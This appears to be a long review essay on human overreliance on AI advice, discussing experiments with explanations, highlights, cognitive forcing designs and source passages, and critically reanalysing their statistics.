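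The easiest biography that the AI got wrong described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI called her a professor, but she was a teacher. The hardest described the founder of a centre that used movement to help children with learning difficulties. The AI chose psychologist, but the dataset listed teacher as the right answer.

The analysis covers 200 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. They first classified nine biographies alone and then 19 with the AI, which was wrong on five of them. For 97 people, software highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer. The other 103 saw the answer without highlights. All the measurements concern 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant classified nine of these alone and the other five with the AI.

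Highlights made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers on easy biographies, but this effect disappeared as difficulty rose. The interaction between highlights and difficulty had an odds ratio of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.64, p = .039). Based on the model's coefficients, the odds of accepting the AI's error on the easiest biography were about 2.7 times as high without highlights as with them. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5, and above that, people with highlights were slightly more likely to accept the error.

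Zhang and colleagues also fitted separate models to three bands of difficulty. The rates below come from those models' coefficients and describe a typical participant.

| Biographies the AI got wrong | No AI | AI's answer | AI's answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong answer** | | | |
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| **Chose the right answer** | | | |
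| Easy | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Hard | 34% | 18% | 20% |

The AI's answer misled some people even on the easiest biographies, so highlights could reduce overreliance there. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, because people could classify those themselves, and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

The statistical support is fragile. The interaction was not significant (p = .118) when the analysis used right answers instead of agreement with the AI. The groups with and without highlights also did not differ significantly, in any of the three bands, in how far they departed from people's unaided answers. The easy and hard bands contain only three biographies each, so one unusual biography could change the pattern.

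The 74% rate of agreement with the AI's errors on hard biographies also overstates the AI's influence, because about half of the people who saw no AI answer chose the same wrong profession. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by asking 12 volunteers to classify the biographies beforehand and removing those on which the AI's error was the most popular answer, but participants in the main study judged some of the remaining biographies differently. Seeing the AI's answer therefore raised agreement with its error by only about 23 percentage points.

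Some of those errors may not be errors. One hard biography describes a woman with a degree in psychology who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The dataset lists her as a psychologist, so the AI's answer, professor, counts as wrong, even though accepting it is reasonable.

Participants earned a bonus of only £0.01 for each right answer, so they had little reason to think long about any biography. A higher bonus might have reduced overreliance on the easy biographies, where a careful reader could find the right answer. More effort probably wouldn't have helped with the Harvard biography.

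### Why hard mazes and hard biographies differ

The red line reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, while highlights reduced it on the easiest biographies. These results are compatible because added difficulty affects checking differently in the two tasks. A larger maze is harder to solve but still has only one right exit, and people can see from the marked path when the AI has chosen a wrong one. A more ambiguous biography lacks the clues that would show which profession is right, and highlighting the remaining words doesn't restore them.

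In the model of how people choose between deferring and checking, the value of a check depends on how many of the AI's errors it catches. A careful person can catch nearly all of them by tracing a marked path, so the choice depends on whether tracing it is worth the effort. With an ambiguous biography, a person can study every highlighted word and still be unsure. This check catches few errors, so people gain little from it even if it takes no effort.

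The easy cases also differ. People almost never accepted a wrong exit in an easy maze, so there were almost no errors for the red line to prevent. On the easy biographies, they accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers, though hardly anyone would have chosen those answers without the AI. They could have caught these errors by reading a few sentences, and the highlights may have drawn their attention to a word that revealed the error or shown that the AI had relied on an irrelevant one.

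Zhang's (2025) dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, covers both the experiment with biographies and the later one with blurred pictures and brain recordings. Zhang concludes that people facing a difficult decision have few clues apart from the recommendation. The biography experiment measured difficulty by how much people agreed, which gives a continuous scale but treats a biography as equally hard for everyone. The later experiment used brain recordings, which avoided that problem but could only sort decisions into easy and difficult.

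Many real decisions take a long time to research and are still hard to make afterwards. A doctor may need an hour to read a patient's file and still face two plausible diagnoses. An explanation that points to the relevant test results could save most of that hour, but the doctor would still have to choose between the diagnoses.

### How people override an AI

An explanation can give people a reason to doubt an answer even if it doesn't prove the answer right or wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed professions from biographies, choosing from the same five options that Zhang and colleagues used. Participants first judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same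 cases with the AI, which was right on ten.

For eight cases, participants saw which features had counted for or against the AI's answer. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | With feature importance | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
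| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues found three ways people came to override the AI. Some had a strong opinion about the answer before they looked at the explanation. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored a prediction that contradicted it. Others used their knowledge of particular features to find fault with the explanation, for example by objecting that age mattered more than the AI had allowed. Still others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

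Feature importance did little to help people use these routes. In the income task, people who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer in eight cases after seeing the features. In five of those cases, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. The profession task had ten such switches, and in four of them people disagreed with the explanation but still accepted the AI's answer. They had found something wrong with the AI's reasoning, but they could not work out the person's profession from that.

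The similar cases gave people something more definite to check, the AI's record. Chen and colleagues' counts for both tasks add up to 23 wrong answers where the AI had also been wrong on both similar cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 20 of them. For the other 55 wrong answers, the AI had been right on at least one similar case, and people got only 14 right. The AI was never wrong on both similar cases when its current answer was right, so this signal produced no false alarms. A signal this clean is unlikely to hold up in a larger set of cases.

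Similar cases also helped when both the person's first answer and the AI's answer were wrong. People then found the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions with similar cases, compared with 3 of 47 with feature importance. Sometimes the examples supplied knowledge the participant lacked. One person guessed that a biography described a psychologist, then switched to teacher after learning from a similar biography that an organisation it mentioned was connected with teaching. Such examples partly solve the problem of ambiguous biographies because they give the reader a clue that the biography alone does not contain.

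These results look like a counterexample to Fok and Weld, because two similar cases cannot prove that an answer is right. People who copied the true answers of the most similar cases would have been right only about 60% of the time, so the gain must have come from reasoning about the cases. But everyone who had the AI's answers also had an explanation, so we cannot tell whether those answers would have produced complementary performance without the similar cases, as they did in the three ambiguous entries in Fok and Weld's table.

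Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory. The participants also knew more about AI than most people, since nearly three quarters often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts. Having to think aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

### Knowing enough to check

Laughlin and Adamopoulos required that people who cannot solve a problem know enough to recognise its solution. Everyone knows enough to check a path through a maze, because everyone knows that it may not cross a wall. On a lung scan, a highlighted mark outside the lung is a warning only to someone who can tell where the lung ends, so a radiologist can quickly make a check that a patient cannot make at all.

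In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared two tasks that ordinary people know different amounts about. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the other, 561 people predicted what kind of forest covered a piece of land. The effects of explanations differed greatly between the tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues' account, showing how much each feature contributed made reliance more appropriate only in the task people knew more about.

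The two tasks differ in more than familiarity, so we can't conclude from this comparison that knowledge caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that a decision can be easy or hard however much a person knows about the subject. Knowledge also didn't make the answers fully checkable. Neither task produced complementary performance, according to Fok and Weld's table, and nobody can confirm in advance that a defendant will reoffend. Knowing about crime may help people notice when the AI gives a strange reason, but that is a weaker check than tracing a path to an exit.

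According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin also found that explanations based on examples improved reliance less than feature importance did, which conflicts with the success of similar cases. Chen and colleagues note that studies of examples have differed in both the kind of example and the task. In their own study, each example came with the true answer, so people could see where the AI had gone wrong before.

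## Making people think before they accept

An interface can make deferring to an AI slower or harder, instead of making its answers easier to check. Designers call this *cognitive forcing*, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

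### Three ways to hold back an answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing with 199 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each picture of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave four replacements, each with an estimated cut in carbohydrates and a flavour score. People could therefore catch an error by comparing the list with the picture and noticing, for example, that the plate held rice but the list didn't include it.

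In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs held them back:

- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the choices.
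- **Wait:** the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Each person used two randomly chosen designs, with 12 scored meals per design. The AI was wrong on three of each 12. Everyone received a flat $2.50, and only the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
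|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Making people think before they accepted the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 points (p = .003). Overreliance for the two choices together fell from 30% to 26%, but this drop was not significant. Even when people were made to think first, they did much worse than people who had no AI in cases where the AI was wrong.

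Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some of the AI's good advice. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people accepted right suggestions, but their averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time.

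People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), but that difference was not significant. They preferred either kind of design to having no AI. Correlations give stronger evidence of a trade-off, since people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to report less trust in the system and less desire to use it.

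### Habit or effort

Forcing could work by breaking a habit of quick acceptance or by ensuring that deferring to the AI no longer saves effort. Buçinca's dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, contains both ideas. It describes forcing as a way to disrupt intuitive thinking and says people can adopt ordinary AI advice with minimal effort.

The update design, which requires a first answer before showing the AI's, illustrates the effort reading. In the earlier model, one person earns 50 cents for a right answer, and solving the task costs them 20 cents in effort. Given the choice, this person accepts the AI's answer and gets 40 cents per case on average. If they must answer first, they have already done the work when they see the AI's answer. Their own answer is then worth 45 cents on average and the AI's 40, so they keep their own. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but their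 payoff falls to 25 cents because they had to do work they would have chosen to skip.

If effort is what matters, the on-demand design should do little, since a click takes almost no effort. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, which fits the habit reading slightly better than the effort reading. But the designs averaged fewer than 50 people each, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

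A better test would vary who has to wait. In one version, everyone would wait 30 seconds before submitting an answer. In the other, only people who took the AI's answer would wait. If a pause breaks the habit of accepting the AI's answer, both versions should reduce overreliance. If people are weighing effort, the second should reduce it much more, because the first adds the same delay to every option. Even then, the first might help a little, since people who have to wait anyway can think without losing more time.

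### When a first answer makes things worse

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested a design very similar to the update design and got the opposite result. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They looked at the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. About half of the 298 people who finished saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the rest answered alone first, then saw it and could revise their answer.

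The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's (p = .001), whether or not they saw an explanation. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues found this surprising because participants who didn't much care could have kept their first answer. Instead, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 35% of the time. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of answering first made people more open to advice.

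Whether people can check the AI's error may also matter. In the meal experiment, they could see the overlooked ingredient on the plate. But a student's file can't show for certain whether the student will drop out, so people who answer first have an opinion but no way to tell whether the AI's is better. Their first answers were right 67% of the time and the AI's 73%, so deferring to the AI was often sensible. However, the result depends on only four wrong AI predictions, which were the same for everyone, and participants earned a flat £3 regardless of how well they did.

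Forcing has also failed in another task where the answer is hard to verify. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatry. But Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to commit to a reading first. That is an improvement only if the drop in agreement was mainly on cases the AI got wrong. Forcing can make people put in more effort, but it gives them no new information, so it should work best where they could have found the right answer themselves.

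### Leaving out part of the explanation

Some designers have tried to make the explanation itself force people to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues showed people only part of the AI's solution, so that they would have to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph, a network of points joined by lines. In another, 210 people corrected text.

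De Jong and colleagues found that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main obstacle were that people don't engage with explanations, leaving a gap for them to fill should have worked better than giving them the full explanation. The verification cost account predicts the observed order, because checking takes more work when people are given less of the path. Someone with the full path can follow it and look for shortcuts. Someone with half of it has to find the other half before they can judge the whole, and someone with nothing has to start from scratch.

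In the earlier example, where a check is worth at most 5 cents, suppose that checking costs 3 cents of effort with a full explanation and 8 cents with a partial one. The person would check only with the full explanation and would otherwise defer to the AI. Other people dislike effort less and would check with either, so across a group, overreliance with a partial explanation would fall between the levels with a full explanation and with none. The maze experiments showed a similar pattern when people had to follow written directions instead of a line.

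The result supports making checking easier rather than adding effort only when people can check the full explanation. If a full explanation lists the factors that made the AI predict a dropout, leaving out half of them removes little that would have exposed an error. Full explanations also contain more information than partial ones, so they may have helped people find errors as well as making them more willing to look.

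Difficulty changed how people responded to the forcing. The first author, de Jong, explains in a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), that participants engaged with it when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use forcing on hard cases, where people most need help catching the AI's errors.

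### Questions about an AI's plan

All of these experiments concerned short answers, but people increasingly use AI for long pieces of writing, where checking means reading a whole draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked whether questions about the AI's plan would help people judge the draft that followed from it. Their 214 participants, from Britain and the United States, did five tasks:

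1. write a library notice, as a warm-up
2. analyse product reviews
3. write a persuasive essay
4. reorganise the minutes of a council meeting
5. summarise a news article

For each task, all participants saw the same AI-written plan and draft. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and each error carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers used this feedback to judge whether each person had accepted the work.

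One group of 45 people picked a step in the plan and inferred the assumptions behind the AI's choice of that step. Another group of 50 picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 answered both kinds of question, and 60 people answered neither.

Overreliance was lowest in the group that examined assumptions and highest in the group that answered what-if questions. The difference was significant (p = .008) but fairly small (V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the experiment does not show that either kind of question reduces overreliance compared with no questions. Underreliance was highest in the group with no questions and lowest in the assumptions group, but none of the differences were significant. The questions had no significant effect on how demanding people found the work.

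Two problems with the analysis weaken the result. The size of the effect implies that the test treated about 285 judgements as independent, although 95 people made three each, so the p-value is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, and it gave the opposite result. In that model, people who examined assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who had no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). The model also shows participants doing better on the flawed plans, although the raw figures show them doing worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had been set up by mistake to predict inaccurate feedback. It would then support assumption questions more strongly than the simple comparison does, but the published description doesn't make clear whether this happened.

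If the difference is real, the content of the questions may explain it. For each step, the assumptions group could choose from possible assumptions a language model had written. An option that states what a bad step takes for granted may reveal the flaw, so this design may have made the plan easier to check as well as adding a delay. The what-if questions came from a template and added no information about the plan. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another sign that people's opinion of a forcing design is a poor guide to whether it works.

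### Who pays and who benefits

People go through a forcing step in every case, including the many where the AI is right. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. Suppose the wait reduced overreliance by 16 points, as the three designs together did for the choice of ingredient. If the AI were wrong a quarter of the time, the wait would prevent one accepted error in every 25 cases, which is 12.5 minutes of waiting per error prevented. If the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, preventing one accepted error would take 625 cases and more than five hours of waiting. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That requires a system that can predict those cases, and an AI may not flag them when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

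de Jong doubts that workplaces under pressure to process cases quickly will keep such delays when a competitor's tool offers the same advice without them. The effect may also wear off. People learn to dismiss repeated security warnings without reading them, and they may learn to answer a forcing question in the same way, or to enter any first answer just to see the AI's. Most experiments last a single session, so they would miss this.

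The benefits of forcing may also go mostly to people who already like to think. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. These are the results for the meals where the AI was wrong:

| | High scorers, ordinary | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
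| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped the high scorers, because only they made significantly more fully correct decisions and accepted significantly fewer of the AI's wrong ingredients. But the researchers did not report a test of whether the two groups' gains differed. Both groups' gains in choosing the ingredient were significant and similar, at 21 and 17 points. Low scorers also accepted fewer of the AI's errors to begin with, partly because they made more errors of their own. So they don't seem to have simply deferred to the AI because they dislike thinking.

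Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether need for cognition matters. *AI Watchdog* describes the failure in psychiatric decisions as especially clear among people with a low need for cognition. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports a study of 1,000 students in Beijing, in which a general willingness to think mattered more than a wish to know whether ChatGPT's claims were accurate. But Cau (2025), who tested explanations without forcing in loan decisions, found no significant difference in accuracy between people with a high and a low need for cognition.

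In the meal experiment, only high scorers liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter steps might suit people less inclined to think hard. An employer who tried this would have to decide which workers need the stricter version, and de Jong warns that experienced professionals may see such a step as a judgement on their competence.

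## Checking answers written by language models

Thinking harder about an answer helps only if people have something to check it against. They can read a language model's argument for its answer in seconds, but a false sentence in that argument can look just like a true one. An error in a maze solution is easier to spot because the line visibly crosses a wall.

### Reading an argument and establishing an answer

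Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to argue for and against the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. In the argument for the claim, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third. In the argument against, it wrote that he ranked fifth, which is correct. Someone who knows nothing about baseball can read both arguments without learning which is right. They could check his rank in a list of managers' wins, but finding and reading the list would take longer.

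The effort of reading an explanation is different from the effort of checking the answer. In the mazes the two were nearly the same, because anyone who followed the red line to its end had also checked the exit. A shorter or more fluent argument is easier to read, but it makes the answer easier to verify only if the reader already knows the facts or can spot a contradiction. A quoted passage can settle a factual question for a reader who trusts the source.

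*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes a related distinction between plausibility and utility. A plausible explanation seems coherent and understandable, while a useful one helps people reach a goal such as making more accurate decisions. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can be very plausible and still make people's decisions less accurate.

### ChatGPT and Wikipedia

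Si and colleagues compared the two kinds of support with 80 people, each of whom judged 20 claims, half of them true. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling other people. There were five groups of 16:

- One group saw only the claim.
- One saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia.
- One saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation.
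- One saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.
- One saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs when it wrote its explanations, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
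|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people who read the explanation were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took less than half as long (1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5). People who had neither were 59% accurate.

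The average includes claims that ChatGPT got wrong. On those claims, 65% of the people who saw an explanation accepted its verdict. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they had not noticed anything wrong. However, 51% of the people who saw only the claim also gave the wrong answer, so seeing ChatGPT's verdict and explanation raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the explanation.

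Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable. At these rates, checking 100 claims with the passages instead of the explanation would take two and a half hours longer. People would correctly judge about four more of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but about six fewer of the claims it got right. The extra time is worthwhile mainly when accepting a wrong answer from the AI is worse than rejecting a right one.

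The passages did not make checking easy, either. Ten paragraphs came to about 1,900 words, so reading them all in 2.5 minutes would have meant reading about 740 words a minute. Most people must have skimmed, perhaps using the keywords that the interface highlighted. The passages also lacked some of the evidence needed to check nearly a fifth of the claims.

People who had only ChatGPT's explanation most often caught its errors by noticing that it had contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of their correct judgements on those errors. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could catch that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. People who also had the passages relied on them for 64% of their correct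 judgements on ChatGPT's errors.

It is unclear whether adding passages to an explanation reduced overreliance. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that the reduction was significant, but their test of the rise from 35% to 43% gives p = .15. Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The explanation cited the passages it drew on, which could have helped people find the evidence faster, but people given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those given the passages alone.

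Seeing both sides of the argument reduced overreliance (p = .009), but it also lowered accuracy when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right (p = .008). People most often chose the argument they found more convincing. That works when the model can't generate a convincing argument for the wrong side, but it fails when the model's output contains a made-up fact, as it did about Torre's rank.

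Si and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, which is very old for a language model. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed questions that chatbots got wrong. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write harder ones. But this drop in errors does not show that the remaining errors are easier to notice.

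### Passages and explanations with a newer model

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and a task closer to office work. They asked 162 people to check tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table gave five answers, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers planted plausible errors, such as moving a Scottish study to Canada, so that about 30% of the answers were wrong.

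One group of 54 people could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third group saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
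| Overreliance | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups (p = .08), but people with the explanation caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% with the article and 81% with the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group.

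The experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary explanation misleads people. Irons and colleagues told participants in the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually prompted the same model that produced the answers to justify every one, including the planted errors, though it sometimes produced objections anyway. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a justification as a second opinion, and they could not open the article to check it.

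With a more accurate AI, the explanation would lead to higher scores without helping people find errors. Suppose the AI were right 95% of the time and each group's rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same. People with the explanation would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for people with the paragraphs. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also be right 95% of the time. People with the paragraphs would do worse because they would reject about one in six right answers, though they might become less suspicious as they got used to a better AI.

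Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as a location, it was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They also seemed more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant (p = .08). Three paragraphs may contain a place name and still leave out one of the threats to an animal, so they can't show that a list is complete. Irons and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

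These results concern people who looked at the support they had. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the support, and they replaced participants who had done this repeatedly. Their experiment therefore measures how well people check with each kind of support, but it provides little evidence about how many would choose to check.

### Sources behind a link and evidence on the page

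Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) studied explanations and sources separately. They first asked people to think aloud while answering factual questions with a language model's help, then ran a large preregistered experiment. According to Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People also rated answers with explanations as better and asked fewer follow-up questions. People overrelied less when the answer came with sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, which fits how people had caught ChatGPT's errors two years earlier.

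In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), participants clicked on one or more of the sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues therefore suspect that the benefit came more from how credible the sources looked than from what they contained. But the clicks could still account for much of the benefit. If a quarter of people opened a source and all of them then rejected an error they would otherwise have accepted, overreliance would fall by 25 percentage points. Clicking was also more likely to help in the experiment than with real chatbots, which sometimes cite sources that do not exist, because the researchers had made sure that the sources contained correct information.

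Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same page as the answer. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants could open two documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

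One group of 69 saw the verdict and percentage without an explanation. Another 69 also saw an explanation of the verdict, and 70 saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict was that the original author had said this only of badly placed windmills, and that a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

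| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Overall, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Explanations made people open fewer documents but had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues do not report how long people spent on each claim, but the whole session, including questionnaires, took about 30 minutes on average.

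This result is compatible with the ChatGPT experiment, although it looks more favourable to explanations. Everyone in the newer experiment saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Si and colleagues compared people who had seen a verdict and its explanation with people who had seen neither, so some of the difference may have come from the verdict. The newer explanations may also have been easier to check because they quoted the evidence.

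Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents reduced overreliance. People also had little reason to accept a doubtful verdict, because they could choose "do more research" and finish with the claim without doing any research. In a newsroom or an office, that choice would mean more work, so people might avoid it more often.

Participants may have opened documents so often because of how the researchers framed the task. In early trials, people had to judge whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's verdict. But participants still knew they were there to assess claims, while someone who asks a chatbot about a train or a recipe usually just wants an answer.

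### Who checks at all

Yazan and colleagues used a setting closer to everyday searching. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on a page that showed a chatbot's answer with links to its sources. They could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button for a web search or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot gave each participant wrong answers to three of the six questions.

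Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two people visited a non-AI website for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Only 1% of visits to these sites came through the chatbot's own links, although the links appeared in its answers.

The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere (p = .92), so they evidently couldn't tell from its answer when they needed to check. People looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, and those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Both patterns fit the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because their checks had exposed several mistakes.

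Financial incentives alone are a weaker explanation for checking every answer. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 per question for accuracy. With an AI that is wrong half the time, even a check that always supplied the right answer would add an average of 5p per question, about what participants earned in 14 seconds from their hourly pay. The people who searched on all six questions must have had other reasons, such as wanting to get the answer right or distrusting chatbots on principle.

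People who visited more ordinary websites were not clearly more accurate (p = .66), probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources disagree. One question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher, so anyone who checked that page would have found the chatbot's error confirmed.

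People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI as a check. But a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

The experiment may also understate how many people accept answers unchecked. Many people left when they learned they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The researchers also excluded people who had finished quickly and agreed with the chatbot every time, judging that they had made no real effort, but some of them may have been behaving as they do at home.

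Half the participants used a chatbot with a friendly tone and emojis. When it was wrong, the odds that they agreed with it were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot (p = .03), but friendliness did not detectably change how often they checked. Both versions gave the same information, so the friendly one gave people nothing more to check.

### Cheaper evidence or mere reassurance

The verification cost account predicts that people will check more when evidence is quicker to use. A comparison between experiments is consistent with this. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on health questions by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), people clicked on links to sources only about 7% of the time. When documents were on the page, nearly everyone opened at least one. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and wording of answers, and none of them randomly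 assigned people to see the same evidence either on the page or behind a link.

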